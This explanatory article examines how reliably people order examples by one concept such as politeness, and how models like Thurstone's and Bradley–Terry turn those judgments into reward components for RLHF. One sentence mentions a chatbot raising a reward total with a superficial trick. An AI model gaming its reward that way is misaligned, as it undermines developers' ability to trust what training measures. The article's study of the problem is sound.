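# How reliably people can order examples by a single concept, and what this means for reward learning

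## What it means to order examples by one concept

Ordering examples by one concept means ranking them from most to least on a single property, such as politeness, harmfulness or distance from an object, without saying how much of it each one has. Psychologists, survey researchers and examiners have long collected such judgments. AI developers also collect them, because a score learned from these orderings can form part of a reward, the number an AI system is trained to increase. If people order the examples inconsistently, or by a property other than the one named, those errors carry over into the reward.

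Suppose that a customer asks a shop's chatbot to redirect a parcel that has already left the warehouse. An annotator, meaning a person who judges examples for training or testing, has to order five possible replies by politeness:

- A: "No."
- B: "No. Read the terms before you order."
- C: "The parcel has left the warehouse, so I can't change the address."
- D: "I'm sorry, the parcel has already left, so I can't change the address. Would you like the courier's number?"
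- E: "A thousand apologies, most valued customer! I am truly heartbroken that I cannot grant your wish today."

Most annotators would presumably put D above C and C above B. Other comparisons are harder. A is curt and B is a rebuke, and it isn't clear which is ruder. E has the most courteous phrases of the five but could be read as mockery. D offers help, and an annotator may rank it higher for that even though the question was about manners. Politeness is the *concept*, or *attribute*, in this example, meaning the one property by which annotators should order the replies. "D is more polite than C" is an *ordinal judgment* because it places one reply above another but doesn't measure the gap between them.

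### From judgments to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots on people's judgments, annotators first compare replies. Developers fit a *reward model*, a learned function that scores any reply, to these comparisons, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts single-objective models, which give one score for how much people would favour a reply, with multi-objective models, which give separate scores for attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Each of these separate scores is a *reward component*.

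Politeness has served as a component in just this way. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, trained a model to score replies on politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and then added the scores:

R = w₁ · politeness + w₂ · meaningfulness + w₃ · actionability + w₄ · safety

The weights w set how much each component counts; in their experiments every weight was 1. A developer can see which component produced a high score and can change a weight without collecting new judgments. Zhang and colleagues also argue that it is harder for a chatbot to raise the total with a superficial trick when the trick has to work on several attributes at once.

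In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) let each concept's weight depend on the user's request, so that politeness could count for more in a reply to a complaint than in a reply to a question about code. For each concept, their method needs only a label for which of two replies has more of it. An AI judge supplied those labels in their experiment, so the work illustrates the design but doesn't measure how well people would label the replies.

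The idea also applies outside text. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, consider a robot arm that carries a cup and should keep it away from a laptop. If a person only demonstrates the task, too many explanations fit. The person might care about the laptop, keeping the cup upright, or taking curved paths. So the person first teaches the robot "distance from the laptop" by itself, then shows how much it matters.

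Numerical scores carry more information than an order, but Bobu and colleagues give two reasons to ask for an order instead. Learning from scores would take a very large set of them, and people are bad at quantifying their preferences precisely. On the second point, *You are an expert annotator* (2024), a paper on rating the intensity of emotions, describes how people favour particular stretches of a scale, and how a single person may reinterpret part of the scale after seeing more examples. One annotator might score replies B, C and D at 2, 5 and 7 out of ten and another at 4, 8 and 9, though both put the replies in the same order. Economists made a similar move a century ago, when Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists had no accurate way to measure amounts of pleasure and should make do with ordinal comparisons.

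Unlike an interval scale, an order does not fix the distances between scores. A weighted sum depends on those distances, so an order alone is not enough to compute one.

### The forms an answer can take

The simplest request is a pairwise choice, such as which of two replies is more polite. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) contains questions of this form about one attribute at a time, including "which response is more harmless?" N replies make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so five replies make 10 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Some designs also ask for the strength of the choice. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), the annotator rates how much better one reply is than the other on a graded scale with zero in the middle. Zero covers both "about equal" and "not sure", which have different implications for whether an order exists.

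A full ranking puts all five replies in order. Developers often split it into its ten pairs. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this practice and notes that rankings carry more information than single pairs but burden the annotator more. Pairs taken from one ranking also can't contradict one another, as ten separate choices could, because the format forces the annotator to be consistent. Rankings therefore cannot show whether a person's separate comparisons would have formed an order on their own.

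With ordered categories, the annotator judges one reply at a time and assigns it to a category such as "impolite", "neutral" or "polite". Some studies use finer scales. In *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (2013), annotators moved a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite", and Srinivasan and Choi (2022), in *TyDIP*, collected politeness scores from −3 to 3 in steps of one half. Even when the categories are numbered, the answers give an order rather than quantities, so *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) treats people's ratings of robot behaviour only as ordered classes. Two replies in the same category have no order between them, and the annotator has to remember the boundaries between categories from one reply to the next.

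Best–worst choice falls between pairwise comparison and full ranking. The annotator sees a few items, usually four, and picks the ones with the most and the least of the attribute. If D is the most polite of A, B, C and D, and B the least, then D is more polite than the other three, and A and C are both more polite than B. These two choices order every pair except A and C, which is five of the six. *Ruddit* (2021) applies the method to the offensiveness of online comments. An item's score is the share of its appearances in which annotators chose it as best, minus the share in which they chose it as worst, as *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) describes.

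Finally, a person can produce a sequence in which the attribute steadily decreases. Bobu and colleagues have people guide the robot arm outwards from directly above the laptop, and call the recorded path a feature trace. Each position on the path should count as closer to the laptop than any later one.

### When answers make an order

Not every set of comparisons amounts to an order. *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* (Tyumeneva and Vergeles, 2021) takes three conditions for an order from the mathematician Otto Hölder. Here, D ≻ C means "D is more polite than C".

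*Asymmetry* means that if D ≻ C, then not C ≻ D. An annotator violates it by choosing D when D is on the left of the screen and C when the positions are swapped.

*Connectedness*, or completeness, means that every pair can be compared, so either one reply has more of the attribute or both have the same amount. A and B may not be comparable in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes several ways in which a comparison can be missing, and these also apply to judgments of rudeness. The annotator may only need to think longer. More than one answer may be open to them, with nothing yet to settle which one they give. Or curtness and rebuke may be two kinds of rudeness that can't be ranked against each other. A forced choice hides these possibilities because the annotator has to pick either A or B.

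*Transitivity* means that if D ≻ C and C ≻ B, then D ≻ B. Three replies whose pairwise judgments break this rule form an *intransitive triad*. The simplest case is a cycle, in which D ≻ C, C ≻ B and B ≻ D. Three pairs allow eight patterns of strict answers, two of which are cycles, so an annotator who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Adding "equally polite" as a third answer gives 27 patterns, of which Tyumeneva and Vergeles count 13 that fit an order and 14 that don't. Random answers then fail more than half the time, so failure rates from the two formats need to be compared with different chance rates.

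Even a careful judge may call two examples equal when they differ by too little to detect, and these small differences can add up to a detectable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a thousand cups of coffee, each containing one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, yet anybody can tell the first cup from the last. Someone could build the same kind of series from chatbot replies by making each slightly warmer than the one before.

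Transitivity may be part of what "more polite than" means, or it may be something to test. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that it is part of what preference means. He compared preference with length, where numbers would make no sense if A could be longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A. His comparison arguably suits a single attribute, such as politeness, better than it suits preference. If politeness works this way, a cycle in someone's judgments shows that they made a mistake or that they changed what they meant by "polite" between pairs. Tyumeneva and Vergeles hold instead that whether a psychological attribute has an order at all is an empirical hypothesis, which researchers should test before they use rating scales. The dispute changes little for anyone who collects training data, because both positions require checking the answers people actually give.

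### Five questions inside "reliable"

The claim that people can "reliably" order replies by politeness may mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often not evidence for another.

We can check whether one person's answers form an order by searching the ten answers for cycles. This requires only one annotator and one sitting.

An annotator's order may change from one day to the next, even if it is internally consistent each time. For example, A could be at the bottom on Monday and B on Thursday. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to explain how this happens. People often form a judgment on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and sometimes they answer without holding any view, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

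Two annotators may disagree about E because one was careless, or because one read it as sincere and the other as sarcastic. In the second case, more care would not resolve the disagreement.

An annotator's standard may shift over time, which is called *scale drift*. After reading insults for an hour, an annotator may rate reply C "polite" when they would have rated it "neutral" at the start. If the shift raises all replies equally, pairwise choices within one sitting stay the same. But merging ratings from different times can put a C judged late above a D judged early, even if D would rank higher by a constant standard.

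People may also judge something other than the named concept. An annotator who ranks replies by word count, longest first, would produce the order D, E, C, B, A, which looks like a sensible ranking by politeness. This ranking contains no cycles, the annotator would produce it again next week, and any number of annotators following the same rule would agree on it without their standard shifting. A less mechanical version is the *halo effect*, in which a general impression or another attribute influences the rating of the attribute in question. For example, D might be rated as more polite because it offers the courier's number.

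In measurement, *reliability* is the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, and *validity* is the extent to which it measures the thing named. The fifth question is about validity. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each annotator can apply their own meaning consistently for months, so tests of consistency alone will not show that they are judging different concepts.

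Clearer instructions can help by specifying which concept annotators should rate. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), for example, has annotators rate helpfulness from 0 to 3 without considering safety. A detailed answer that raises ethical concerns should still score fairly high, and a bare refusal scores 0. But no wording can ensure that people are able to set aside a harm they have just noticed.

Three measures of agreement between annotators recur throughout the research. *Percentage agreement* is the share of items to which annotators give the same answer. *Rank correlation* measures how similar two orderings are, usually on a scale from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

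Percentage agreement and alpha can differ widely. If two annotators give the same answer on eight of ten pairs, their percentage agreement is 80%, but tossing coins would give about 50%. Observed disagreement Dₒ is then 0.2 and expected disagreement Dₑ is 0.5, so alpha is only 0.6. Two common measures of rank correlation are Kendall's tau and Spearman's coefficient. *Metric Match* (2026) explains that Kendall's tau is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order and how many they put in opposite orders. If two rankings of the five replies differ only in swapping A and B, they agree on nine of ten pairs, which gives a tau of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Spearman's coefficient, which is computed from rank positions, is 0.9 for the same two rankings.

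The choice of measure can also determine what counts as agreement. If one annotator places every reply exactly one box higher than another does, their percentage agreement is zero but their rank correlation is perfect. For a designer who wants only the order, the rank correlation is the relevant figure. None of these measures answers the fifth question, because they show that annotators apply a scheme consistently, and the scheme may still miss the intended concept. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) makes this point about agreement measures in general.

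### One attribute or overall preference

Much of the evidence about human feedback for AI comes from asking people which of two replies is *better*, which is a different question from how the replies compare on one concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "partial preferences" for judgments in one respect and "total preferences" for judgments all things considered. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an idealised link between the two as a list of attributes, such as politeness, factual accuracy and length, each with a weight that changes with the context.

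Overall preferences can form a cycle even when people choose carefully. In an example that the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher George Schumm, someone chooses between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The person prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, the other two colors are equally attractive. The preferences form a cycle because a different attribute decides each comparison. The same can happen when annotators compare chatbot replies, if accuracy decides one pair and tone decides the next.

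So agreement figures for overall preference can overstate or understate how well people agree on a single concept. Two annotators may order the five parcel replies identically by politeness and identically by usefulness, yet disagree about which reply is best because they weight the two differently. Their overall disagreement would then make their judgment of each attribute look less reliable than it is. But an overall choice can also be easier than a single-concept one. When a correct answer and a wrong one have the same courteous tone, nearly everyone can tell which is better, though hardly anyone can tell which is more polite.

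The boundary between a single concept and overall quality is not sharp. "Helpful" appears in many lists of attributes, but it is so broad that judging helpfulness is close to judging overall quality. Distance from a laptop is at the other extreme, since people's answers can be checked against a physical measurement. Politeness falls somewhere between them because it is narrower than overall quality but can't be physically measured.

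## How a noisy comparison is modelled

An annotator who compares replies C and D on ten separate occasions may pick D as the more polite eight times and C twice. The rate of these less frequent choices gives an estimate of how far apart the replies are in politeness, even though the choices count as errors if the aim is only to rank the replies. This is because people mix up examples that are close together on an attribute more often than examples that are far apart. The standard models that turn comparisons into scores are based on this idea.

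### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

*A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, models a comparison of two examples in two steps. Each example gives the person an impression of how much of the attribute it has, and this impression varies from one look to the next. The person then picks the example that seems to have more of the attribute. Thurstone called the standard deviation of an example's impressions its *discriminal dispersion*. Reply E, with its thousand apologies, presumably has a large dispersion, because the same annotator may find it charming one day and sarcastic the next.

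Write s for an example's average impression, which serves as its latent value, and σ for its dispersion. If both impressions follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, so does the difference between them, with the standard deviation

σ_DC = √(σ_D² + σ_C² − 2rσ_Dσ_C)

where r is the correlation between the two impressions within one judgment. The annotator picks D whenever the difference is positive, so

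P(D over C) = Φ((s_D − s_C) / σ_DC)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Running the formula backwards turns a proportion into a distance:

s_D − s_C = σ_DC · Φ⁻¹(P(D over C))

If D beats C 75% of the time, D lies Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.67 units above C, where one unit is the standard deviation of the difference. An even split gives a distance of zero, and an 84% win rate gives a distance of about one.

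The correlation r covers cases in which an annotator's impressions of the two replies are related. An annotator in a generous mood may find both replies more polite than usual, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because an ordinary reply looks curt next to a very courteous one. For a given win rate, a higher r implies a smaller distance between the replies.

Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing of examples that makes impressions follow a bell curve, rather than assuming that such a scale already exists in the mind. The definition is still testable, because the spacing that works for one example also has to work for its neighbours. But it defines distance by how often people confuse two examples. At a distance of one, people order the pair the "wrong" way round 16% of the time, which doesn't obviously correspond to a fixed difference in politeness.

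The full equation has too many unknowns to estimate. If r can differ for every pair, each new pair adds another unknown, so no amount of data is enough. If r is the same for every pair, n examples give 2n − 1 unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 pairs to estimate them from. At least five examples are needed, which give nine unknowns and ten pairs, so the five parcel replies would be just enough.

Thurstone therefore listed five cases. Case I is the full equation for one person who judges every pair many times. Case II applies it to a group whose members each judge every pair once. Case III assumes r is zero, Case IV also assumes the dispersions differ only slightly, and Case V assumes they are all equal. Under Case V the distance is √2 · Φ⁻¹(P) dispersions, so a 75% win rate puts D 0.95 dispersions above C, which is the same gap as before in a different unit.

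Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, describe Case V as the most popular version and note that it also holds if the correlations are equal rather than zero. Thurstone himself recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected Case IV to be more useful. He also thought extending the model from one person to a group was safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Reply E could produce such a split if half the annotators read it as sincere and half as mockery. Their impressions would then form two clusters, and the average would fall between them, where almost no one's impression lies.

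### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a different formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a and b are the latent values of replies A and B, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The odds that A wins are exp(a − b), so a 75% win rate, or odds of three to one, corresponds to a difference of ln 3, about 1.10. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these odds. The formula follows from Thurstone's two-step account if the impressions have a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, instead of a normal one.

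In practice the two models are hard to tell apart. Suppose D beats C 75% of the time and C beats B 84% of the time. Case V adds the distances (0.67 + 0.99) and predicts that D beats B 95% of the time. Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds (3 × 5.25) and predicts 94%. The gap is more visible at the extremes. If both win rates are 90% instead, Case V predicts 99.5% and Bradley–Terry predicts 98.8%, or one upset in about 190 comparisons against one in 82. Tsukida and Gupta advise that the choice makes little difference to the results.

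More importantly, both models need the lower example to win some of the time if the result is to be more than a rank order, as the statistician Mosteller pointed out in work on Case V. If D beats B in all 20 of their comparisons, the formula makes the distance infinite. A common fix is to count half of one comparison as a win for B. That gives D 19.5 wins out of 20 and a distance of 1.96 standard deviations. With 100 unanimous comparisons, the same fix gives 2.58, so the estimate depends on how many comparisons the developer ran.

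Tsukida and Gupta prefer maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the whole set of answers most probable. It can then estimate the distance between D and B from upsets in other pairs, such as D against C and C against B. This doesn't help with a reply that wins every comparison it appears in. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) notes that the standard models give such a reply an infinite score, so the analyst has to add a penalty to keep the score finite. The comparisons that people find easiest therefore provide the least information about distance.

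### Three strengths of transitivity

When answers vary, transitivity has to be stated in terms of probabilities. Suppose an annotator picks D over C at least half the time, and C over B at least half the time.

- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that they pick D over B at least half the time.
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires that they pick D over B at least as often as in the less decisive of the other two comparisons.
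- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires that they pick D over B at least as often as in the more decisive one.

If the two win rates are 60% and 80%, D has to beat B at least 50%, 60% or 80% of the time respectively.

Bradley–Terry and Case V both imply the strong version. The distance from D to B is the sum of two shorter distances, and the noise is the same for every pair, so the longer comparison must be at least as decisive as either of the shorter ones.

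Real judgments often violate strong transitivity. Nearly everyone will call "No, sorry." more polite than reply A ("No."). If annotators split evenly between A and reply B, the rebuke about reading the terms, because curtness and rebuke are hard to weigh against each other, then strong transitivity requires nearly everyone to call "No, sorry." more polite than B, just because of one added "sorry". He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, trace this kind of argument to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen. They also cite a 1992 review which found that choices frequently violate strong transitivity but often satisfy the weak and moderate versions.

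Strong transitivity can fail even when the concept is precise. In an experiment described by He and Natenzon, Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. People picked the larger one 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. Because they split evenly between the two equal rectangles, strong transitivity would require 85% in both cases. The noise depended on which two rectangles people compared, even though area is a single attribute with a correct answer.

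Thurstone's general equation can produce almost the same numbers. If D and E have the same latent value, 1.41 above A, and the dispersion is 1 for A and D but 3 for E, then D beats A 84% of the time, E beats A 67% of the time, and D and E split evenly. A developer who used Case V to place D and E by how often they beat A would put E less than half as far above A as D. E would be placed lower because it is ambiguous, although it is just as polite on average.

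He and Natenzon prove that moderate transitivity holds exactly when choice probabilities have the form

P(i over j) = F((u_i − u_j) / d_ij)

where F is an increasing function, u is the value of an item, and d behaves like a physical distance, so that going from i to k directly is never longer than going through j. Thurstone's general model has this form, with σ_DC in the place of d, except when two impressions are perfectly correlated. So the general model guarantees moderate transitivity, though not the strong version.

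Pooling people can remove even the weak version. Suppose that three annotators rank three of the replies, and each is perfectly consistent:

- the first ranks them A, B, E
- the second ranks them B, E, A
- the third ranks them E, A, B

Two of the three annotators put A above B, two put B above E, and two put E above A. The pooled data form a cycle with win rates of two thirds, though no annotator's own judgments are cyclic. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to show that pooled preference data need not fit Bradley–Terry. A random utility model is any model in which each choice follows an order drawn at random. Drawing one of these three annotators at random for each choice gives such a model, so the example contradicts the claim in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) that all random utility models satisfy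 strong stochastic transitivity.

| Source of the noise | Transitivity guaranteed |
|---|---|
| Equal for every pair (Bradley–Terry, Case V) | Strong |
| Varies by example and by pair (general Thurstone model) | Moderate |
| People who hold different orders | None |

Averaging can also hide disagreement. If half the annotators rank three replies D, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, D, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone tossed a coin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise answers alone can't identify such hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more items are necessary. In this example, full rankings would reveal the split because only two of the six possible orders would appear.

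### What the simple models leave out

**Inattention.** Both models assume that the annotator looked at the replies. Suppose instead that on a fraction λ of trials the annotator clicks at random. Then

P(D over C) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) · F(s_D − s_C)

where F is the normal or logistic curve. With λ at 10%, no reply can win more than 95% of the time. A pair that every attentive person would order the same way ends up only 1.64 standard deviations apart under Case V. Transitivity checks won't catch this. Random clicks pull every win rate towards one half but keep the win rates in the same order, so data that satisfied strong transitivity before will still satisfy it.

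**Ties.** In Thurstone's law, the annotator reports every difference between two impressions, however small. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* observes that judges often cannot state a real preference, and that common methods forbid ties, ignore them, or divide them between the two items. A model can instead allow ties by adding a threshold τ, so that the annotator answers "equal" whenever the difference between the impressions lies between −τ and τ.

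Cattelan fits both kinds of model to the choices of 303 students in Vienna, who said where they would rather spend a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Splitting the ties evenly gives London an estimated 66% chance of being chosen over Paris. The threshold model gives 61% for London, 28% for Paris and 11% for no preference. Both models give the same ranking of the six universities, but Cattelan warns that the results can diverge when ties are common. The students were giving overall preferences, and ties may well be more frequent when people judge one narrow attribute, because two replies can differ in many ways and still be equally polite.

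**Just-noticeable differences.** In the coffee-cup example, "equally sweet" is not transitive. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) models judgements like this. In the simplest form of the model, each item has a score, and a person ranks one item above another only if its score is higher by more than a fixed threshold. With scores of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 and a threshold of 1, the first and second items tie, as do the second and third, but the third ranks above the first. This structure is called a *semiorder*. Luce also lets the threshold change along the scale.

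A tie means that two replies are too close to call, not that they are equally good. Merging tied replies into one group, and then merging that group with the next, could eventually put clearly different replies together. Thurstone's model avoids this by replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual slope, so even a tiny difference moves the win rate slightly above 50%. The two models are hard to tell apart with data, because distinguishing a 51% win rate from an even split takes about 10,000 comparisons of the same pair.

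**Differences between people.** A careful annotator might pick D over C 90% of the time and a less discerning one 60%. If they answer equally often, their pooled rate is 75%, the same as for two people who each pick D 75% of the time. A model can account for such differences by giving each annotator their own amount of noise. Cattelan describes another approach, in which each person's latent value for an item is a shared value plus a personal deviation. This approach also allows one person's answers to be related, whereas the simple models wrongly treat all answers as independent. If an annotator dislikes effusive replies, that dislike affects every comparison that includes E, so four comparisons of E by that annotator are weaker evidence about E than one comparison from each of four people.

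**Presentation order.** An annotator may favour whichever reply comes first. The model can account for this by adding a constant to the first reply's score, as sports statisticians do for the home team. If the first of two equally polite replies wins 60% of the time, coming first multiplies a reply's odds of winning by 1.5. A reply that would win 75% of the time without this effect then wins 82% when it comes first and 67% when it comes second. The effect is easy to estimate and remove if annotators see each pair in both orders, but if D always comes first, the effect becomes part of D's score.

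### Telling lack of fit from noise

All these complications show up as gaps between the observed win rates and those the fitted scores predict. But gaps also arise by chance. If the true win rate is 75% and an annotator makes 20 comparisons, the observed rate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points.

Psychometricians in the 1950s worked out how to separate the two. For each pair, they split the observed result (after a transformation that makes the chance error about equally large for all win rates) into three parts:

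result for i and j = (s_i − s_j) + d_ij + b_ij

The first part is the difference in scale values. The second, d, is the pair's own deviation from the one-dimensional model. The third, b, is binomial error, the random error from a finite number of yes-or-no answers. The analyst can estimate the expected size of b from the number of judgments. Repeating the experiment also helps separate d from b, because d stays the same while b varies between rounds. The original illustration used handwriting specimens that judges compared more than once.

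Ratios of these three variances work like reliability coefficients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the variances are 70 for scale values, 10 for misfit and 20 for binomial error. A repeat of the experiment would reproduce 80% of the variation, but a single score per example could account for only 70%. Four times as many judgments would cut the binomial error to 5, which would raise the reproducible share to 94% but leave misfit at 12% of the total. Extra judgments do not reduce the misfit d, so data can be highly repeatable and still not lie on a single scale.

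The model fits comparisons of handwriting fairly well. In *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods*, the average gap between the predicted and observed proportions was under 0.03. How good this fit is depends on the number of judgments, since chance alone would produce gaps of about that size with 200 judgments per pair of evenly matched specimens.

A more formal test compares the gaps with those in simulated data that obey the model. In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) fit the scores on half of the comparisons, then measure how far the other half departs from the predictions, correcting for binomial error. They reject the model if the departure is larger than in 95% of the simulated data sets. They ran this test on data from a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, using many random splits of the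 data. For both the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models, the departure exceeded this limit in about 10% of the splits with only a few chatbots and about 60% with 21 chatbots.

This evidence is about overall preference, where different qualities can decide different votes. It doesn't show that comparisons of politeness or harmfulness would fit the model as badly. Makur and Singh also kept track of which answer came first, so the order may account for some of the misfit.

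Cycles need the same treatment, since noise alone produces some of them even when every example has a fixed place on one scale. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of which films language models favour, compares the number of cycles with the number in two kinds of simulated data, one generated from coin tosses and one from the fitted Bradley–Terry scores, using the same pairs and the same number of comparisons for each. It then checks how well the scores predict pairs left out of the fitting. The procedure does not depend on who makes the choices, so it would work equally well for human annotators.

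Skipping the check is risky because the fitting procedure returns scores whether or not the model holds. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the procedure finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data, with each pair weighted by how often it was compared. The developer's choice of pairs can therefore decide the ranking, as it does for the three annotators whose pooled judgements form a cycle. If all three pairs are compared equally often, A, B and E get the same score. If A and B are compared more often than the other pairs, the fitted order is A, E, B. If B and E are compared more often, it is B, A, E.

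A good fit can also be misleading. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits automatically if the winner and the loser of each pair come independently from two separate sources. For example, a developer might have one program write polite replies and another write rude ones, then label the polite program's reply as the winner of every pair. The model would fit those data perfectly, but the fit would be no evidence that people can order replies by politeness.

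When the misfit is real, its pattern often points to the cause. The analyst can detect a position effect by comparing the two presentation orders. Gaps that cluster around one reply suggest that the reply is ambiguous. Gaps that vanish when each group of annotators gets its own scores suggest that the groups rank the replies differently. If accounting for these causes doesn't remove the misfit, the analyst can use a model that doesn't assume an order at all, such as the one proposed in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026). Cattelan describes a version of Bradley–Terry that gives each item two scores instead of one. It can represent cycles, but it doesn't produce a final ranking, and a reward component needs a single number for each reply.

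## How ordered ratings are modelled

When an annotator labels replies one at a time as "rude", "curt", "polite" or "very polite", statisticians model the labels much as Thurstone modelled comparisons. In their model, the annotator compares the impression a reply makes with the boundaries between categories, rather than with the impression another reply makes. These boundaries are called *thresholds*, and four categories have three of them.

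### Thurstone's successive intervals

Thurstone's own version is the method of successive intervals, which Adams and Messick (1957), in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, set out formally. Judges sort examples into ordered categories, either one judge many times or many judges once each. If the impressions of an example follow a bell curve with average s and dispersion σ, then

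P(rating ≤ k) = Φ((t_k − s) / σ)

where t_k is the threshold at the top of category k. The analyst knows how many ratings fell into each category and works backwards to the thresholds, averages and dispersions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 16% of ratings for reply C are "rude", 34% "curt", 19% "polite" and 31% "very polite", while the effusive reply E gets 16%, 15%, 9% and 60%. C's running totals, starting from "rude", are 16%, 50% and 69%, which correspond to −1, 0 and 0.5 on a standard bell curve. E's are 16%, 31% and 40%, which correspond to −1, −0.5 and −0.25. Setting C's average at 0 and its dispersion at 1 puts the thresholds between categories at −1, 0 and 0.5, and gives E an average of 1 and a dispersion of 2. The "polite" category is then half as wide as "curt". An older method, equal-appearing intervals, assumed equal widths.

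The psychologist S. S. Stevens called the bell-curve assumption "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales", because it seemed to turn an order into distances without further evidence. Adams and Messick replied that the assumption can fail. From one threshold to the next, C's values rise by 1 and then 0.5, while E's rise by 0.5 and then 0.25, so C's rise is twice E's both times. If the ratio changed, no pair of bell curves with shared thresholds could produce the two sets of ratings. Stevens still had a point, because the distances come from the assumed shape. Adams and Messick also show that if the impressions can have any shape, every data set fits and only the order of the thresholds is fixed.

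The check can also miss the kind of split that worried Thurstone. For example, 400 ratings of E might consist of 160 "rude", 20 "curt", 10 "polite" and 210 "very polite", because some annotators read it as mockery and others as sincere. These ratings pass the check, and the model describes them as one very wide bell curve, with an average of about 1 and a dispersion of about 8. A single bell curve can also look like a split if the thresholds are unevenly spaced. *Ordinal Predicted Variable*, a worked chapter on these models, gives an example with three peaks on a seven-point scale, where about 20% of the ratings fall at each end, 26% in the middle and 8 or 9% in each of the other categories. So the shape of a histogram is poor evidence of whether annotators agree.

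### Proportional odds

In 1980 the statistician Peter McCullagh described the version that most researchers now use. It replaces the bell curve with the similar logistic curve and gives every example the same amount of noise. If x is the latent value of a reply, then

P(rating ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t_k − x)))

For a reply with x = 0.5 and thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.18 for a rating in the lowest category, 0.38 for the lowest two together and 0.62 for the lowest three. Subtracting each total from the next gives probabilities of about 0.18, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.38 for the four categories.

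The value 0.5 lies between the thresholds for the third category, but the fourth is the most likely rating because it has no upper limit and so includes every unusually favourable impression. A single rating therefore gives little information about a reply. Many ratings of the same reply, or ratings of many similar replies, can still give a good estimate of x.

As with Bradley–Terry scores, only differences matter, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. If the amount of noise is also unknown, the analyst has to choose a unit too. *Ordinal Predicted Variable* describes two conventions, one that fixes the lowest and highest thresholds at chosen numbers and one that fixes the average and spread of the latent values. Latent values from two analyses can therefore be compared only if both use the same convention and the same reference examples.

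The model is called *proportional odds* because raising x multiplies the odds of a rating above each threshold by the same factor. The odds for threshold k are exp(x − t_k), so raising x by 1 multiplies them by 2.72. Under this model, a change that raises a reply's odds of being rated above "rude" must raise its odds of being rated "very polite" by the same factor. That may be false for politeness. An apology might move a reply out of "rude" but do little to move it into "very polite", where an offer of help counts for more.

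Survey data show how to check the assumption. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial on ordinal regression, give the answers of several hundred Americans who were asked in 2006 whether the government should fund stem-cell research. Their counts yield these odds for respondents with moderate and liberal religious beliefs:

| Odds of an answer above | Moderate | Liberal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
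| "definitely not fund" | 9.9 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| "probably not fund" | 3.1 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| "probably fund" | 0.35 | 0.73 | 2.1 |

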